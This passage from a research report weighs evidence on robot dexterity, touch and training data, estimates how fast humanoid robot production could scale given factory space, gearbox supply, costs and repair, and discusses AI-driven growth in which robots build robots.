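The experiment shows how much people use touch, but the participant did light the match, even though she had lost the feeling in her fingertips only moments earlier. A reader of the essay objected that an algorithm could learn the same task from different inputs. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that Stenger's dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He added that cameras can't help with reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and pulling out the right object by feel.

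The strongest evidence against Brooks comes from a list of chores he had cited in support of his own view. Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed 15 tasks for humanoids in September 2025, including spreading peanut butter and unlocking a door with a key. He expected it to take a year or more before robots could do the hardest. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15. They had simple grippers and no force sensors, and people had guided them through each task by remote control hundreds of times.

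Holson told Scientific American that he had thought the key and peanut butter tasks would require force sensing. The company's robots have wrist cameras close enough to show the rubber on the fingers bending or the knife pressing into the bread, and the model can infer the force from how things deform. So a robot can do some delicate work by sight alone if it can see the point of contact.

Brooks's bag is a different case, as is a connector that a technician plugs in by feel at the back of a crowded server. Holson says nobody knows yet how a robot should find keys in a pocket, and that touch sensors are far behind cameras in quality, cost and durability. He also warns that robots that completed his tasks might fail with a different table, light or sock. A video of a robot unlocking a door shows that it can do the task, but not how often it succeeds.

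#### Whether the training data leave out too much

By the time Brooks wrote, Figure and Tesla had both announced that they would train their humanoids on video of people doing things. Teleoperation captures somewhat more than video, but Holson noted in 2025 that operators couldn't sense the forces at the robot's wrists, could do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them, and felt nothing through its skin. He guessed from videos that the resulting precision was one to three centimetres, which is enough for handling towels.

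The premise is now less accurate. Infobae reports that DeepMind's training for Gemini Robotics 2.5 used a Chinese data set with 5,000 hours of handling, which gave several kinds of robot a shared sense of touch. Brooks praised a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which a person's hand drives a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away. The robot hand's sensors record touch while the person feels some of the forces in its joints.

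The company LiberAI found that 10,000 hours of recordings from a hand-tracking glove were more useful for training than 2 million hours of web video. That supports Brooks's view that the right data matter more than the amount. But the glove's advantage came from recording the hand's position and path, so the experiment doesn't show that the video was less useful because it lacked touch data.

Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its model on more than a million hours of first-person video. The company says that adding more of this video raised the success rate on precise manufacturing tasks from 20% to between 80 and 90%, with no change to the later training. If independent testers confirmed this result, it would be good evidence that video contains much more of what a robot needs than Brooks allowed.

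#### Whether earlier successes depended on chosen inputs

Besides speech, Brooks discusses image labelling and language models. Programs that label images have traditionally used a network structured to treat a cat the same way wherever it appears in the picture, an idea engineers took from research on the visual systems of cats and monkeys. For text, software first breaks words into about 50,000 common pieces and places each piece near others that appear in similar contexts. People had already developed ways to record sights and words for others to see or read later, but nobody has a standard way to record a touch and play it back.

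That history is accurate but may not support such a strong conclusion. Since 2020, many image models have used a more general design that cuts the picture into patches and learns most of the rest. With enough data, these models match or beat older ones, which suggests that the older models' built-in structure was partly a substitute for data. A robot that works by sight can also use the engineering that went into cameras. The lack of a good way to record touch is therefore a serious problem only for tasks that need touch.

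Brooks adds that robots may be learning the wrong thing. Most learn to go straight from what they sense now to what they should do now, whereas a person seems to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. Gemini Robotics 2.5 has moved some way towards this by using one model to track the steps in a job and another to control the arms and hands.

### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks the amount of data is a bigger obstacle than most people realise. He asked how long a person would take to read all the text that developers use to train a large language model, and got about 100,000 years. The arithmetic is easy to check. Somebody reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would get through about 131 million words a year. In 100,000 years that comes to 13 trillion words, which is about the size of a modern training set. Robots have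 nothing comparable:

| Training data | Hours | Years, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Meituan's robot recordings | 15,060 | 1.7 |
| Dyna Robotics' video of people | 1 million | 114 |
| LiberAI's recordings and video of people | 2.2 million | 251 |
| Text for a language model, as reading time | 876 million | 100,000 |

Goldberg doubts that video of people can fill the gap. In an interview quoted by Scientific American, he said such pictures don't show "the actual detailed motions that the humans are performing". He proposes that companies use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for paid work, then collect data while the robots do it. The time needed to close the gap would then depend on the number of robots. Working around the clock, 10,000 robots would take ten years to record 100,000 years of experience, while a million would take just over a month.

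The estimate measures how much text language models get, not how much experience a robot needs. An hour of reading contains very little data compared with an hour of seeing. LeCun has calculated that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times more data through their eyes than the biggest language models get from text. By his measure, four years of seeing provide more data than Goldberg's 100,000 years of reading. A robot could also start from a model that already contains a lot of knowledge about the world, so it wouldn't have to learn everything from its own recordings.

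Holson gives a more practical reason to expect robots to need a lot of data. He says each step towards handling more varied situations seems to take about ten times as much data as the one before. Three such steps would turn one day of recording into nearly three years, unless developers used more robots or found a better method.

### What remotely operated machines have shown

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, thinks robot bodies are already good enough. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have since used remote-controlled machines to build structures underwater and perform surgery. Binder argues that if an AI could control these machines as well as people do, they could do the same skilled work without a human operator.

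These jobs support him, but each had something in its favour that a general-purpose robot might lack:

- **Radioactive material.** The early manipulators had mechanical linkages that passed forces back to the operator's hands. Operators could therefore feel some of what they were doing.
- **Underwater work.** Oil companies fit seabed equipment with large handles and standard sockets that a robot's tools can grip. The engineers changed the job to suit the machine.
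- **Surgery.** For more than twenty years, surgeons using the leading surgical robot had almost no sense of touch and judged force by watching the tissue stretch. This is good evidence that delicate work is possible by sight, but the instruments are specialised and a nurse changes them.

Binder also mentions people who farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no touch sensors. Users do feel the cable that opens the hook pulling on their shoulder harness, but the hook is still much cruder than the hands on the latest humanoids. Binder is therefore right that a good controller can do a lot with a bad hand.

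He doesn't say how fast remotely operated machines work, and he concedes that people found them worthwhile only where a person couldn't be present. Slow work is acceptable inside a radioactive chamber or on the seabed, where the alternative is no work. Slowness is a bigger problem in an economy where robots have to build more robots.

PhAIL's figures allow a rough test, because a person and several models controlled the same robot. A person working by hand was about 21 times as fast as the best model, and that gap has two parts:

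$$\frac{1331}{64}\;=\;\frac{1331}{330}\times\frac{330}{64}\;\approx\;4.0\times 5.2.$$

Using the robot instead of human hands slows the work by a factor of 4, and replacing the human operator with a model slows it by a further factor of 5.2. Arkhangelskiy puts this second factor at about 7, using a measure of time per item that penalises unrecoverable failures more heavily. Software was therefore the larger part of the problem, but a model that imitated the operators perfectly would still have left the robot at a quarter of human speed.

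The factor of 4 probably exaggerates how much the robot's body limits it, because a teleoperator has to steer an arm with different proportions from their own, without feeling what it touches. An AI that learned by trial and error might do better with the same arm. But moving spoons between bins is easy for a two-fingered gripper, and the body could be much more limiting when fitting a seal or untangling a cable.

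A robot that works at a quarter of human speed can still be useful. If it moved 330 items an hour for 24 hours, it would do about three-quarters as much as a person working at full speed for eight. At 64 items an hour, it would do 14% as much as that person and need somebody's attention every four minutes.

Better control can also make a robot much faster without any change to its body. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment by the evaluator Robocurve, in which Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. With its original control software, Astra succeeded in five of ten attempts, with a median time of 16.6 minutes. It spent most of its time waiting between movements, a delay that better hands would not have fixed. Robocurve then gave it tools for adjusting speed and sending several commands at once, and the same model on the same arms succeeded in all ten attempts, with a median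 time of 4 minutes. Ten trials is a very small sample, and a person would take seconds.

Claims about hardware need similar care. Tianji Intelligence (2026) says its new prototype hand has 21 independent movements, can return to a set position to within 0.05 millimetres, and presses with 10 newtons at the fingertip, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. That precision is hundreds of times finer than the one to three centimetres Holson saw in learned tasks, so mechanical precision was hardly what limited those robots. But an adult can pinch several times harder, and the hand was only on static display at the conference. Brooks says that no hand with jointed fingers has been strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry, which is why most robots still use two parallel fingers or suction cups.

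### Changing the job to suit the machine

A robot might not need human dexterity if people redesigned the work. Binder observes that programming agents don't type on keyboards, and suggests that a robot could likewise have its tools mounted directly on its arm. A robot with a built-in screwdriver, for example, wouldn't have to learn to hold one. Lee's suggestion of bigger knobs would also reduce the dexterity a robot needs.

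Warehouse robots can already pick up soft shipping packages without any progress in robot fingers. Brooks describes how these packages and suction-cup grippers developed together, until suction became the fastest and easiest way to pick the packages up.

Brooks can accept all of this, because he mainly disputes the claim that humanoids will step into existing jobs without any changes to those jobs. He expects plenty of robots with wheels, grippers and extra sensors, which people will still call humanoids. Binder doesn't think robots will necessarily resemble people either. So the two disagree less about machines than it first seems, and much of their remaining disagreement is about how much of the work people can redesign.

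Robots can most easily take over work in new factories, where engineers can choose suitable connectors, containers and fasteners before building the production line. Existing mines, power plants and data centres contain a huge amount of equipment made for human hands, which will need repairs until it wears out. These repairs are especially hard for robots because damaged parts, such as a bent bracket or a stripped screw, no longer match the design. An AI would therefore need more dexterous robots to do without people quickly than it would if it could wait for a generation of equipment designed for robots.

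### How to tell a bad body from bad control

Cotra would like a graph showing how robot hands improve over time, and wonders whether $100 million would buy a great hand. If so, engineers already know how to make good hands and the problem is mainly cost. Lee agrees that humanoids' capabilities are worth watching, along with their cost and ease of repair.

A fairer test of the robot's hand would extend PhAIL's comparison by having people do the same job with their bare hands, then while holding the robot's gripper, and then by teleoperating the whole robot, with and without force feedback. Researchers already use hand-held grippers to record demonstrations, so this wouldn't require new equipment. If people became much slower when they held the gripper, the robot's hand would be the cause. If they slowed down only when teleoperating, the arm or the controls would be the more likely cause.

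An AI would then do the job with the same robot. While it was slower than the teleoperator, better control could still help. If it became faster than the teleoperator and then stopped improving despite more training, the robot's body would probably be the limit. A job that neither could do, even with plenty of time, would be the best evidence that robots need better hands.

Testing Brooks's claim about touch requires a separate experiment. Two copies of a model would train on the same demonstrations, but only one would receive the touch and force data. The tasks should include some where the camera can see the contact and some where it can't, such as seating a connector behind a panel. Brooks would be largely right if the model without touch stayed far behind on both kinds of task, however many demonstrations it got. If it caught up only on the visible tasks, touch would matter mainly for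 work out of sight, and engineers could reduce the need for touch by adding cameras or making equipment more accessible.

The tests would also have to be much longer than most published ones. If a robot doesn't fail in $n$ attempts, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand attempts therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At the speed of the best model in PhAIL's test, that would take about 47 hours. The testers would then have to repeat the test in unfamiliar places to learn whether the robot could do the job elsewhere.

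## How quickly working robots could be built in large numbers

Even if engineers solved the problems with hands and control, factories would still have to build the robots. In a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière ask how fast factories could build them if robots could do most manual tasks and buyers wanted as many as they could get. They assume that people run the expansion, and they leave the case of robots building other robots for later work.

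### Output in 2025 and 2026

Their estimates for 2025 cover five types of robot:

| Type | Output in 2025 | Doubling time, on the 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four legs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | about 2.7 years |

The figure for arms may be slightly low. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024.

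Denain and Rivière think the humanoid trend is a poor guide to the future. It began with a few hundred machines, and most buyers have wanted them for research or marketing because the robots can't do much useful work. The quadruped trend is more reliable, since firms buy those robots for inspection and security. Chinese makers now sell a basic quadruped for about $1,600, more than 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics charges.

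Humanoid output kept growing quickly in 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of the year and more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). The firm forecasts over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure in its *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Tripling in a year means doubling roughly every seven and a half months.

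Other counts for the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) cites 19,100, from the research firm Smart Analytics Global. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) cites a Chinese trade alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone. Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes the head of another industry body, who puts China's total above 40,000. Definitions may explain some of the gap. According to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), the Chinese maker Unitree objects to its rival Agibot counting robots on wheels. If output doubles every seven months, though, starting from a count twice as high means reaching any later level of output only seven months sooner.

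### How many do paid work

Counterpoint also breaks down the first half of 2026 by use. Applied to 22,000 robots, its percentages give approximately these numbers:

| Use | Share | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment and performances | 33.6% | 7,400 |
| Research and collecting training data | 27% | 5,900 |
| Guiding and serving the public | 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% | 2,800 |
| Warehouses and logistics | 4.9% | 1,100 |

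So fewer than 4,000 humanoids went to factories and warehouses, and many of those were on trial. In December, IT之家 quoted a Counterpoint analyst who said this kind of use was still at the proof-of-concept stage. The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) quotes Susanne Bieller of the International Federation of Robotics as saying carmakers run pilots with "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" of humanoids per plant. Wang estimates that only around 10% of the humanoids made in 2025, or about 2,000, went into real-world use.

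Robots can also do paid work outside factories. Agibot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of 2026, and another Chinese maker, Galbot, has robots in daily use at pharmacies. A robot rented to dance at a party is also doing paid work, but that is little evidence that robots could run a copper mine. Counting commercial uses like these may explain why Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, while Counterpoint puts factories and warehouses at 18%.

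Some of the demand comes from the Chinese state. Fortune (2026) cites Morgan Stanley's finding that state-owned enterprises placed many of China's humanoid orders in 2025, which came to more than 2 billion yuan ($295 million). Orders like these help factories gain experience, but they are weak evidence that the robots pay for themselves.

### How much the doubling time matters

Starting from 16,000 humanoids in 2025, yearly output would grow like this:

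| Doubling time | Doublings by 2031 | Output in 2031 | Years until output reaches 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12 | 65 million | 2.5 |
| 9 months | 8 | 4 million | 3.7 |
| 12 months | 6 | 1 million | 5.0 |

Lengthening the doubling time from six months to nine cuts the 2031 figure by a factor of 16. The growth Counterpoint reports for 2026 falls between those two rows, but one year of data is weak evidence of a trend.

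Most market analysts expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030. Bank of America expects 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. Both forecasts imply doubling every 12 to 13 months. Wang is more cautious and expects no commercial turning point until after 2032, and shipments for real-world use of just over 700,000 by 2035. These analysts estimate how many robots people will buy if the technology improves gradually, whereas Denain and Rivière examine what factories could do if robots suddenly became good enough to replace a large share of manual labour.

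### What happened when demand jumped before

For an answer, they look at wars, when governments suddenly wanted far more of some complicated product. They compare how much output grew each year before and after the shock:

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
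| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases. Quadruped output doubles every ten months, so it grows by a factor of 2.3 a year. Multiplying that factor by 1.4 gives 3.2, or a doubling about every seven months, and multiplying it by 2.2 gives a doubling about every five months.

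For humanoids, the scenario assumes that the jump in demand comes at the end of 2027, when output is about 200,000 a year and its doubling time has slowed to nine months. Output would go from multiplying by 2.5 each year to multiplying by between 3.5 and 5.5, and would reach between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

Wartime production is an imperfect guide to how fast robots could be built. A government at war can order car factories to make tanks, which nobody is likely to do for robots. But the market for a machine that replaces most manual workers could be far larger than the market for tanks, so investors might put up more money. The cases also differ a lot. Synthetic rubber had the fastest growth in the table but still took four years to become an industry. Ukraine's drone makers started in small workshops and reached more than two million drones a year without waiting for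 large factories.

### Buildings and workers

Humanoids are more like cars than cheap drones, so their makers would probably have to wait for factories to be built. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic for a robot factory in China if money is not a constraint, but building one takes two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant there is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to refit a large plant in Louisville to make electric vehicles.

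Nearly all humanoid makers are Chinese, but in late July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, quadrupeds and related parts on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng* (2026). American buyers may therefore have to rely more on robots made in the places where factories take longest to build.

The study estimates the floor space needed from a factory in Oregon where the American firm Agility makes humanoids. The factory covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it could make 6,000, or about 0.09 a year per square foot, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, equal to 20 of Tesla's Texas plants. Building the factories would take around 40,000 workers and running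 them another 40,000 to 120,000, which is a small number for a country the size of China.

However, the Oregon factory makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at 500 a year, making ten million humanoids a year at the same output per square foot would take 1.4 billion square feet, or about 250 of those Tesla plants. The factory's output may be low only because it is short of orders, but nobody has yet shown that a humanoid factory can make as many robots per square foot as the study assumes.

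### The shortage of gearboxes

Most of a humanoid's parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so even a million humanoids would hardly affect those markets. Precision reducers, the gearboxes between motors and joints, are in the shortest supply. A small motor spins fast but with little force, and the reducer trades speed for the force needed to lift a leg.

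If the world makes $S_i$ of part $i$ each year and every robot needs $n_i$ of them, yearly output can't exceed

$$\min_i\frac{S_i}{n_i},$$

the smallest of these ratios. Denain and Rivière's design has 6 planetary reducers, for heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and 4 cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows. World output is about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones. Dividing gives 500,000 humanoids a year in both cases, about 30 times the output of 2025 and ten times Counterpoint's forecast for 2026. A third kind, the strain wave reducer, would allow a million. So would the supply of torque sensors, with a little to spare.

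The real limit today is lower, because these figures are based on humanoids using the world's entire supply. Many industrial arms also use cycloidal reducers, and factories installed more than 600,000 arms in 2025. If other machines used half the supply, the limit would fall to 250,000 humanoids.

Better hands would need more gearboxes. By the study's count, Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators in each hand, and if the industry copied that design, each robot might need three times as many gearboxes or more. But the extra gearboxes would be tiny, so they would come from different production lines than the ones for the thighs. Robots for warehouses and light factory work could also do without such elaborate hands.

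Nothing suggests the limit is permanent. Reducers must be accurate to within micrometres, which is demanding but far easier than making chips, and doesn't require clean rooms. On existing plans, the study projects that reducer output will double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. It estimates that if demand jumped, output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

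Limits on factories and gearboxes make the study's estimated range lower than the one it derived from wartime production. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity, leaving about two years of rapid production. Denain and Rivière consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. A rate above 15 million would require unusual luck with gearboxes, and probably robots with simple hands.

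Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a much higher number by comparing the weight of cars and robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kg each. If car factories switched to 80 kg robots and were half as efficient, they could produce nearly a billion a year, perhaps within five years. But weight is probably the wrong measure, because a humanoid has many small joints that somebody must assemble and test. With Denain and Rivière's figures for floor space, the same factories would make about 80 million a year. A billion humanoids would also need 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd acknowledges that some other part might become the bottleneck, and that the expansion could take much longer if car factories turned out unsuitable.

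### What each robot would cost

Unlimited demand is only realistic if robots become cheap. Manufacturing costs tend to fall by a steady percentage each time production doubles, a pattern known as a learning curve. Todd assumes a 20% fall, which is what happened with solar power. If a robot costs $C_0$ at first, its cost after $n$ doublings is

$$C_n=C_0\times 0.8^n.$$

Todd starts from a cost of $100,000 per robot and output of 10,000 robots a year. Doubling output ten times would raise it to about 10 million a year and cut the cost per robot to about $11,000, similar to the cost of making a car. He thinks the cost could eventually fall to $1,000 or $2,000, since a humanoid robot contains about a tenth as much material as a car.

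The result depends heavily on the percentage. Todd mentions estimates from other industries between 5% and 40%:

| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 |
| 20% | $11,000 |
| 40% | $600 |

The starting price is also uncertain. Unitree launched its small G1 humanoid in 2024 at about $16,000, but it almost certainly couldn't do a miner's work. A robot capable of that work might cost much more than $100,000 at first.

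Todd then works out the cost per hour. A $10,000 robot that works around the clock for three years costs about $0.40 an hour. Maintenance at a third of the purchase price each year doubles that, and electricity adds $0.03. Running the AI might cost $10 an hour at first, but he expects that to fall threefold each year, which would bring it to about a cent after six years. The total would then be under $1 an hour, far below a worker's wage in a rich country.

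### Batteries, wear and repair

The learning curve covers only the robot's manufacturing cost. Todd also assumes a maintenance budget and three years of continuous work per robot, and both assumptions are generous. Three years is about 26,000 hours, while Figure's trial at BMW lasted 1,250 hours.

Lee's example of a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week shows how much durability could matter. Suppose an $11,000 robot needs a $200 repair after every week of work. The repairs cost $1.19 per working hour, nearly three times the hourly cost of the robot itself. If each repair also takes a week, an employer has to buy two robots to keep one working.

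Repairs need people as well. If each technician could fix 50 robots a week, 10 million robots that each broke down once a week would need 200,000 technicians. That is more than the study's highest estimate of the workers needed to build 10 million robots a year. If each robot broke down once a year, fewer than 4,000 technicians would be enough.

The number of robots in use also depends on how long they last. At steady output, it equals yearly output multiplied by the average lifespan in years. Factories that make 10 million robots a year can support 30 million if each lasts three years, but only 5 million if each lasts six months. Estimating the size of the robot workforce therefore requires a forecast of lifespan as well as output.

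Batteries are probably an easier problem. Lee describes a prototype that runs for an hour or two on a charge. If charging took as long, each job would need two robots. IDC points to batteries that can be swapped without switching the robot off, though these require spare packs and someone or something to change them. A robot that stands at a workbench all day could stay plugged in.

The effect of safety certification is harder to quantify. Wang considers the lack of established standards a key barrier wherever humanoids work near people. Cutting the power usually makes a factory machine safe, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over and may land on someone. Certification applies to a design, so it adds little to the cost of each robot when many are built, but it can delay sales by years. Robots that have wheels or work behind a fence avoid much of this problem.

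### Delivery robots and driverless taxis

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether past robots are a guide to how fast humanoids will spread. Lee is cautious partly because of the Starship Technologies delivery robots he saw at George Mason University. He suspects that they spread slowly because they needed engineering work to make them reliable and easy to repair, still required human labour, and made little profit.

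Starship's fleet has grown since, but from a tiny base. Realtid's *Robot med sex hjul levererar pizza billigare än människor* reports that it went from 127 robots in 2018 to 2,414 at the end of 2025, doubling about every 20 months. Over the same period, the company cut staff interventions per kilometre by about 87%. Starship Technologies (2026) put the fleet at more than 3,000 in June. The company is now abandoning American campuses like the one Lee visited. It served more than 60 of them and will move 1,200 robots to cities, according to King (2026) in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*. However, Wolman (2026) reports in *שליחות קטלנית 2026* that San Francisco has restricted delivery robots and Toronto has taken them off its pavements, while they are popular in China, Japan and South Korea.

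Driverless taxis took longer to get working. Lee recalls that ten years ago the software of Waymo, Google's sister company, handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* puts the fleet at about 3,000 cars, based on filings from December 2025. By October 2026 it had about 4,000, according to Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Stumpf attributes the plan to unnamed sources. It would require the fleet to double every six months, compared with growth of about a third over the previous year.

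Waymo has grown faster than its fleet size suggests, with weekly paid rides rising tenfold in less than two years, to 500,000. But Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, roughly 500 times Waymo's annual total at that rate. Waymo's existing fleet also has spare capacity. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that the company's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger.

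Some of the reasons for this slow growth wouldn't apply to a capable general-purpose robot. Waymo and Starship need permission to operate on public streets, where a mistake can hurt a stranger. The owner of a mine or factory can keep people out of the way and rearrange the site. A delivery robot is useful only where enough people want small deliveries, but a robot that could replace many kinds of worker could move to another job when demand for the first one fell. It could also start with work where mistakes do little harm, such as sorting returned parcels, whereas a driverless taxi has to be extremely reliable before it carries its first passenger.

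Repairs are just as much a concern for humanoids, and may be a bigger one. A Starship robot is a wheeled box that travels at walking pace, while a humanoid has dozens of joints that bear loads all day. A robot that does many jobs can also fail in many ways, and one that loads boxes reliably may not fix pipes reliably. Waymo needed well over a decade to become reliable at driving, which is only one job.

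But most of that decade went into making the cars work, and the assumption here is that the robots already work. Cotra asked Lee whether it would then be right to extrapolate a clear production trend, as people do for solar panels. He agreed that manufacturing growth is "a very predictable thing" once it has started, but still doubted the robots would be cheap enough to repair.

Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the needed human abilities to between 100 million and a billion robots. If the first batch were 1,000 robots, their number would have to double every 6 to 14 months, a range that overlaps with the one Denain and Rivière consider. At Starship's pace, even 100 million would take about 28 years, so Lee expects capable humanoids to spread considerably faster than delivery robots did. The larger disagreement is over when this growth would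 start, since Lee doesn't think anybody is close to building the first prototype.

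## How fast robots that build robots could multiply

If people run the factories, robot output depends partly on how fast companies can hire and train them. That limit would disappear if robots could do all the work of making robots. Production could then accelerate as the robots multiplied, which Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an industrial explosion in their research note for Forethought. They divide it into three stages:

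1. AI systems plan the work and direct the people who do it by hand.
2. Robots and other machines replace those people, including in the factories that make robots.
3. Nanotechnology takes over from the robot factories.

The stages would overlap, since firms would automate one job at a time and keep people longest in the jobs where they had the biggest advantage. Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start later and go more slowly than the rapid improvement of AI software. The amount of computing that AI chips do per dollar doubles about every two years, and the efficiency of AI programs doubles in a year or less. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robot technology takes one to four years to improve by as much.

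### A tenfold rise in output before robots matter

Davidson and Hadshar think that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold with no better robots. They multiply three gains:

| Source of the gain | Increase | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run firms | 3× | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
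| More manual workers | 2× | Office workers whose jobs AI has taken move into manual work |

The product is 12, which they round down to 10. This gain equals a little over three doublings and can happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

The gain from better-run firms looks too large to me. In US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. Using 1.5 instead of 3 lowers the total to 6, and even part of that 50% comes from things like location and pricing that an AI manager couldn't copy. The multiplication also counts some gains twice, since a well-run firm is ahead partly because its workers are more productive. And twice as many workers can produce twice as much only if they have the machines and materials. For example, extra staff at a power station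 already running at full capacity won't generate more electricity.

Still, a doubling or tripling of output would be enormous by historical standards, and it would need no progress in robot dexterity. It would also give later robot factories a much larger industrial base to draw on.

### Two routes to a doubling time of about a year

The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Forethought estimates how fast it could double if robots built other robots, assuming today's physical technology and cheap AI that can control a robot as well as people control their bodies.

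One estimate, by Davidson and Hadshar, compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital (buildings and equipment). (The note prints both figures as billions, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, factories would take about two years to produce as much value as their capital is worth. Davidson and Hadshar then allow for slow construction and the cost of labour, which lengthen the time, and for factories that run day and night, which shortens it. They think superhuman management could make production another two to four times faster, so they estimate a year or less.

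The other estimate is based on how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does a similar calculation for a $50,000 job and gets a return of about 200% a year, with payback in under six months. It treats this as a soft lower bound on growth, because outside investors attracted by such returns could pay for new robots before the old ones had earned the money.

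But spending more money can only speed up factory construction so much. To double the number of robots in five months, companies would have to build new factories in weeks. Those factories would also add far more to the price of each robot. If the number of robots, and therefore factories, doubled every year, a company that normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years of production would have to recover it in one. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems mostly go away at a doubling time of about two years. They then shorten the estimate to about a year, because AI would replace the expensive engineers and managers. But their appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades", so a year is at the fast end of their range. They call the document a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its conclusions.

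They also expect growth to speed up. If robots become twice as easy to make, they can multiply twice as fast. Forethought estimates from cost trends in other industries that this doubling in ease would happen after robot numbers had doubled between one and five times. Todd assumes that costs fall by 20% with each doubling of production, which would roughly halve them after three doublings ($0.8^3\approx 0.51$), in the middle of Forethought's range.

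Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three six months each, and the next three three months each. There would be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years, compared with nine years if every doubling took a year. If the pattern continued, the number of robots would become infinite at the end of year six, so physical limits would have to break the pattern before then.

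Both of Forethought's estimates leave out most of the supply chain. Estimating how fast the whole chain could grow requires tracking what every industry in it needs.

### Von Neumann's growth model

Von Neumann supplied one in 1937, more than a decade before his lectures on self-copying machines. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* describes an economy as a list of activities, each of which uses some goods and produces others. Row $i$ of a table $A$ records what activity $i$ uses, and row $i$ of a table $B$ records what it produces. If $x$ lists how much of each activity goes on, the economy can become $\alpha$ times as large each period provided that

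$$x^{T}B\;\geq\;\alpha\,x^{T}A.$$

In words, this period's output of every good must cover what the activities will use next period, when each is $\alpha$ times as big. Von Neumann looked for the mix of activities that allows the largest $\alpha$. When growth is continuous, people usually quote a rate $g$ instead, and the doubling time is $\ln 2/g$, or about $0.69/g$. This report calls the largest such $g$ the von Neumann growth rate.

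The model requires the economy to make every good it uses, which is the same as full closure. Von Neumann also assumed that the economy could get as much labour as it needed, and he counted workers' food and other necessities as inputs. The first assumption is unrealistic for people, who take about twenty years to grow up, but it would be close to true for robots.

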